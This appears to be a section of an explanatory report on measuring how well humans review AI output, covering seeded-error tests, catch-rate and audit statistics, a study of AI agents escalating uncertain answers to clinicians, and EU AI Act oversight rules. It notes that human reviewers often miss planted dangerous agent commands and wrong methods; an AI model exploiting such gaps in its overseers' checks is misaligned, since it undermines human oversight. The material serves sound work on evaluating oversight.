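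Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats that software inserted into their images. That figure is useful for comparing screeners or noticing a decline, but it may differ from the catch rate for real weapons. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. On average, the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had put it inside a bag. If screeners learn to recognise badly inserted pictures, their scores can rise without their getting better at finding weapons.

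Reviewers can sometimes tell that an error in AI output was planted. Editing a correct report by hand may change its style, and a dangerous command pasted into a routine task can look out of place. The safest errors to plant are the model's own past errors, with the details changed. Before the test, a few reviewers who won't take part can try to tell the planted errors from real ones. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors are too easy to recognise.

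The company must also prevent harm from any seed the reviewer misses. Anthropic made sure that the dangerous commands it planted never ran. A hospital would need to withdraw a seeded report before it reached a patient's file.

### How many seeds, and how often

A catch rate based on a few seeds is very imprecise. With *n* seeds and a catch rate of *s*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

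With 100 seeds and a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, and reducing it to ±5 takes nearly 400 seeds. If ten reviewers share the 100 seeds, each gets only ten, which is far too few to judge an individual because the margin is about ±31 points. The average may also hide one reviewer who misses nearly everything.

Placing many seeds in a short time creates a different problem. It raises the base rate of errors, which leads reviewers to flag more items, so the test makes them look better than they are in ordinary work. The table shows how large the effect could be for a reviewer who checks 400 items a day when 1% of the real items are wrong. It uses the formula from the section on rare errors, with a sensitivity of 2 and a miss treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

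| Seeds a day | Share of all items that are wrong | Working days needed for 100 seeds | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – | 44% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2% | 25 | 58% | 4% |
| 16 | 5% | 6 | 75% | 9% |
| 36 | 10% | 3 | 85% | 17% |

A company that finishes its test in about a week would measure a catch rate of 75%, but the same reviewer would catch only 44% of errors on an ordinary day. The formula assumes that reviewers adjust fully to the new base rate. In the earlier search experiment, people seem to have adjusted less, so the true rate on an ordinary day may be between 44% and 75%.

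Slow seeding, as in the nine-month mammogram experiment, reduces the distortion. A company with less time can at least report the false-alarm rate alongside the catch rate. An evaluator needs both to calculate the reviewer's sensitivity, which is 2 in the table's third row, and use it to estimate the catch rate at the real base rate. To measure the false-alarm rate, someone has to check every flagged item that was not a seed, because some of these will be real errors.

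The other option is to keep seeding permanently, as airports do. The test and the daily work then have the same base rate, and the reviewer is more willing to flag real errors too. But with 16 seeds a day, the reviewer in the table would raise about 35 false alarms a day instead of six, and someone would have to deal with them.

To test whether performance declines during a session, evaluators should place seeds at random positions and report the catch rate, false-alarm rate and time per item for each part of the session. Every reviewer should complete the whole session, so that the early and late results come from the same people. Comparing parts of a session takes more seeds than estimating a single average. With 50 seeds early and 50 late, and a catch rate around 50%, the margin of error for the difference is about ±20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like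 the one among Anthropic's testers, evaluators need about 100 seeds in each part.

Several seeds in one session can also influence each other. The programmers who checked an agent's code seemed more suspicious just after a visible failure, and a reviewer who has just caught a seed may be too. Using one seed per session avoids this but requires many more sessions. If a company uses more than one, it should leave long gaps between them and wait until the end of the test to tell reviewers how they did.

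### Correcting an audit for missed errors

The catch rate also changes what an auditor can claim after finding nothing wrong. The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor catches only a share *s* of them, the chance that any one transcript both contains a failure and leads to a flag is *p* × *s*, where *p* is the failure rate. The chance of *n* clean reviews is then

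(1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5%, as in the original rule, gives an upper bound of

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*).

| Auditor's catch rate | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews | Failures a day still possible, at 100,000 actions | Clean reviews needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 75% | 1.3% | 1,300 | 400 |
| 50% | 2% | 2,000 | 600 |
| 13.6% | about 7% | 7,400 | 2,200 |

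The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. An auditor who reads transcripts at their own pace should do better than someone answering prompts, so the row illustrates how bad the problem could be. But even an auditor who catches half of the failures has to read twice as many transcripts to support the same claim.

The catch rate is itself an estimate. If an auditor caught 50 of 100 seeded failures, the true rate could be from about 40% to 60%, so the bound after 300 clean reviews could be from 1.7% to 2.5%. A cautious auditor would report the higher figure.

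The correction covers only the kinds of failure that were seeded. Suppose the auditor catches 75% of seeded failures but none in which a correct result comes from a wrong method, as when the laboratory agent used one fly to represent the whole group. For failures of that kind *s* is zero, and no number of clean reviews gives any bound, so the choice of errors at the start of the test matters a great deal. Reporting a separate catch rate for each kind of error would show which kinds the auditor tends to miss, but each rate needs its own set of seeds.

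### How much review a system needs

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, instead start from a target level of reliability and ask how much human review an AI agent needs for the agent and its reviewers to reach it. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer, and every answer below a chosen level of confidence would go to a clinician.

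If *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the accuracy of those answers and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

For each agent, the researchers used half of the questions to find the confidence level that needed the least review and the other half to check it. They required the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound to reach 76%. The table's third row gives the accuracy of the answers accepted without review, which follows from their published figures.

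| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Reviewer success needed to reach the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 look the same on a benchmark, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Comparing two agents at one reliability target is rather rough, since some agents state only a few levels of confidence and so can't be set to send exactly the right number of cases to a person. That does not explain the difference here, because Sonnet 5 reached a higher estimated reliability with less review.

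The requirement for a lower bound also mattered. The agent GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% with only 10.9% of its answers under review, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Someone who looked only at the estimate would have deployed it with the least review of all.

The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of the cases sent to a person would end up right. That may be optimistic, because cases where an agent's answer is uncertain are probably harder for people too, and a clinician who sees the agent's answer may follow it. If clinicians approved every answer they received, accuracy would stay at about 73% for both agents, below the target.

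A hospital could test the assumption by measuring its clinicians' success on a sample of escalated cases and comparing it with the required figure in the table's last row. If clinicians got 75% of the escalated cases right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. The sample has to consist of cases that the agent would really escalate. If each agent was equally accurate in both halves of the data, GPT-5.4 would have been wrong on a little over a third of the answers it sent to a person, and Sonnet 5 on more than half. Clinicians would therefore not face the problem of rare errors, but they would have to redo much of the work.

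### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this requirement. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and its legislative history does not explain why lawmakers chose it.

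The duty does not apply yet, because a change to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as education and asylum decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, the requirements will not cover many reviewers. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and an ordinary coding agent would usually not be among them.

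Awareness is also much easier to provide than good review. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual or a warning on the screen is enough. Either may reduce mistakes somewhat but, like the training in the flight-simulation experiment, would probably do little about errors that nothing on the screen indicates. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and a reviewer's awareness is weak evidence of what share of errors they would catch.

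Laux and Ruschemeier see a further mismatch in how duties are divided. The provider must make reviewers aware of automation bias, but reviewers make their mistakes at the deployer, the hospital or agency that uses the system. The deployer must assign people with the necessary skills and competence, and it also decides how many cases they get and how long they have for each. A provider can improve the display, but it can't give a hospital's radiologists more time.

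Enforcing the duty would be difficult too. To find that automation bias affected a decision, a court would need to know the right answer and what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. For many decisions, neither is available. The tests described above could supply both for a group of reviewers, since testers know the right answer in cases with seeded errors and a comparison group shows what people decide without the AI. The tests could show that a bank's reviewers follow wrong recommendations far too often, but not that any one applicant lost a loan for that reason.

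EU rules can go further, as they do in airport security, where a screener's permission to keep working can depend on a measured catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Standards bodies were still developing the standards in 2025, and it is unclear whether any will require companies to measure their reviewers. A reference to research would not create that requirement by itself.

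### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green doubts that such rules protect people at all. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify an algorithm it could not otherwise defend by pointing to the official who signs each decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

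*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs enough power to change the system's behavior or its effects, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors had the power to approve a claim but decided without the information in the patient's file. By these conditions, the remedy would be to change the doctors' working arrangements.

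The two positions are closer than they seem, since Green also allows human oversight where evidence supports it. He would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. The evidence on whether people can oversee AI is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. So a general claim that people can or can't oversee AI is of little use to an agency deciding about one system.

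The four conditions can't settle that question either. An experienced radiologist in a well-run hospital may meet all of them and still miss cancers because they are rare. Mitchell and colleagues, citing Green among others, similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Without a measured catch rate, a list of conditions could become the kind of reassurance Green warns about.

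The disagreement matters most when reviewers fail the test. The conditions in Sterz and colleagues' account help identify what to fix, such as missing information or a reviewer who has no real authority to say no. Green's argument is a reason to consider not using the system, particularly if the agency would never have accepted its error rate without a person checking the results.
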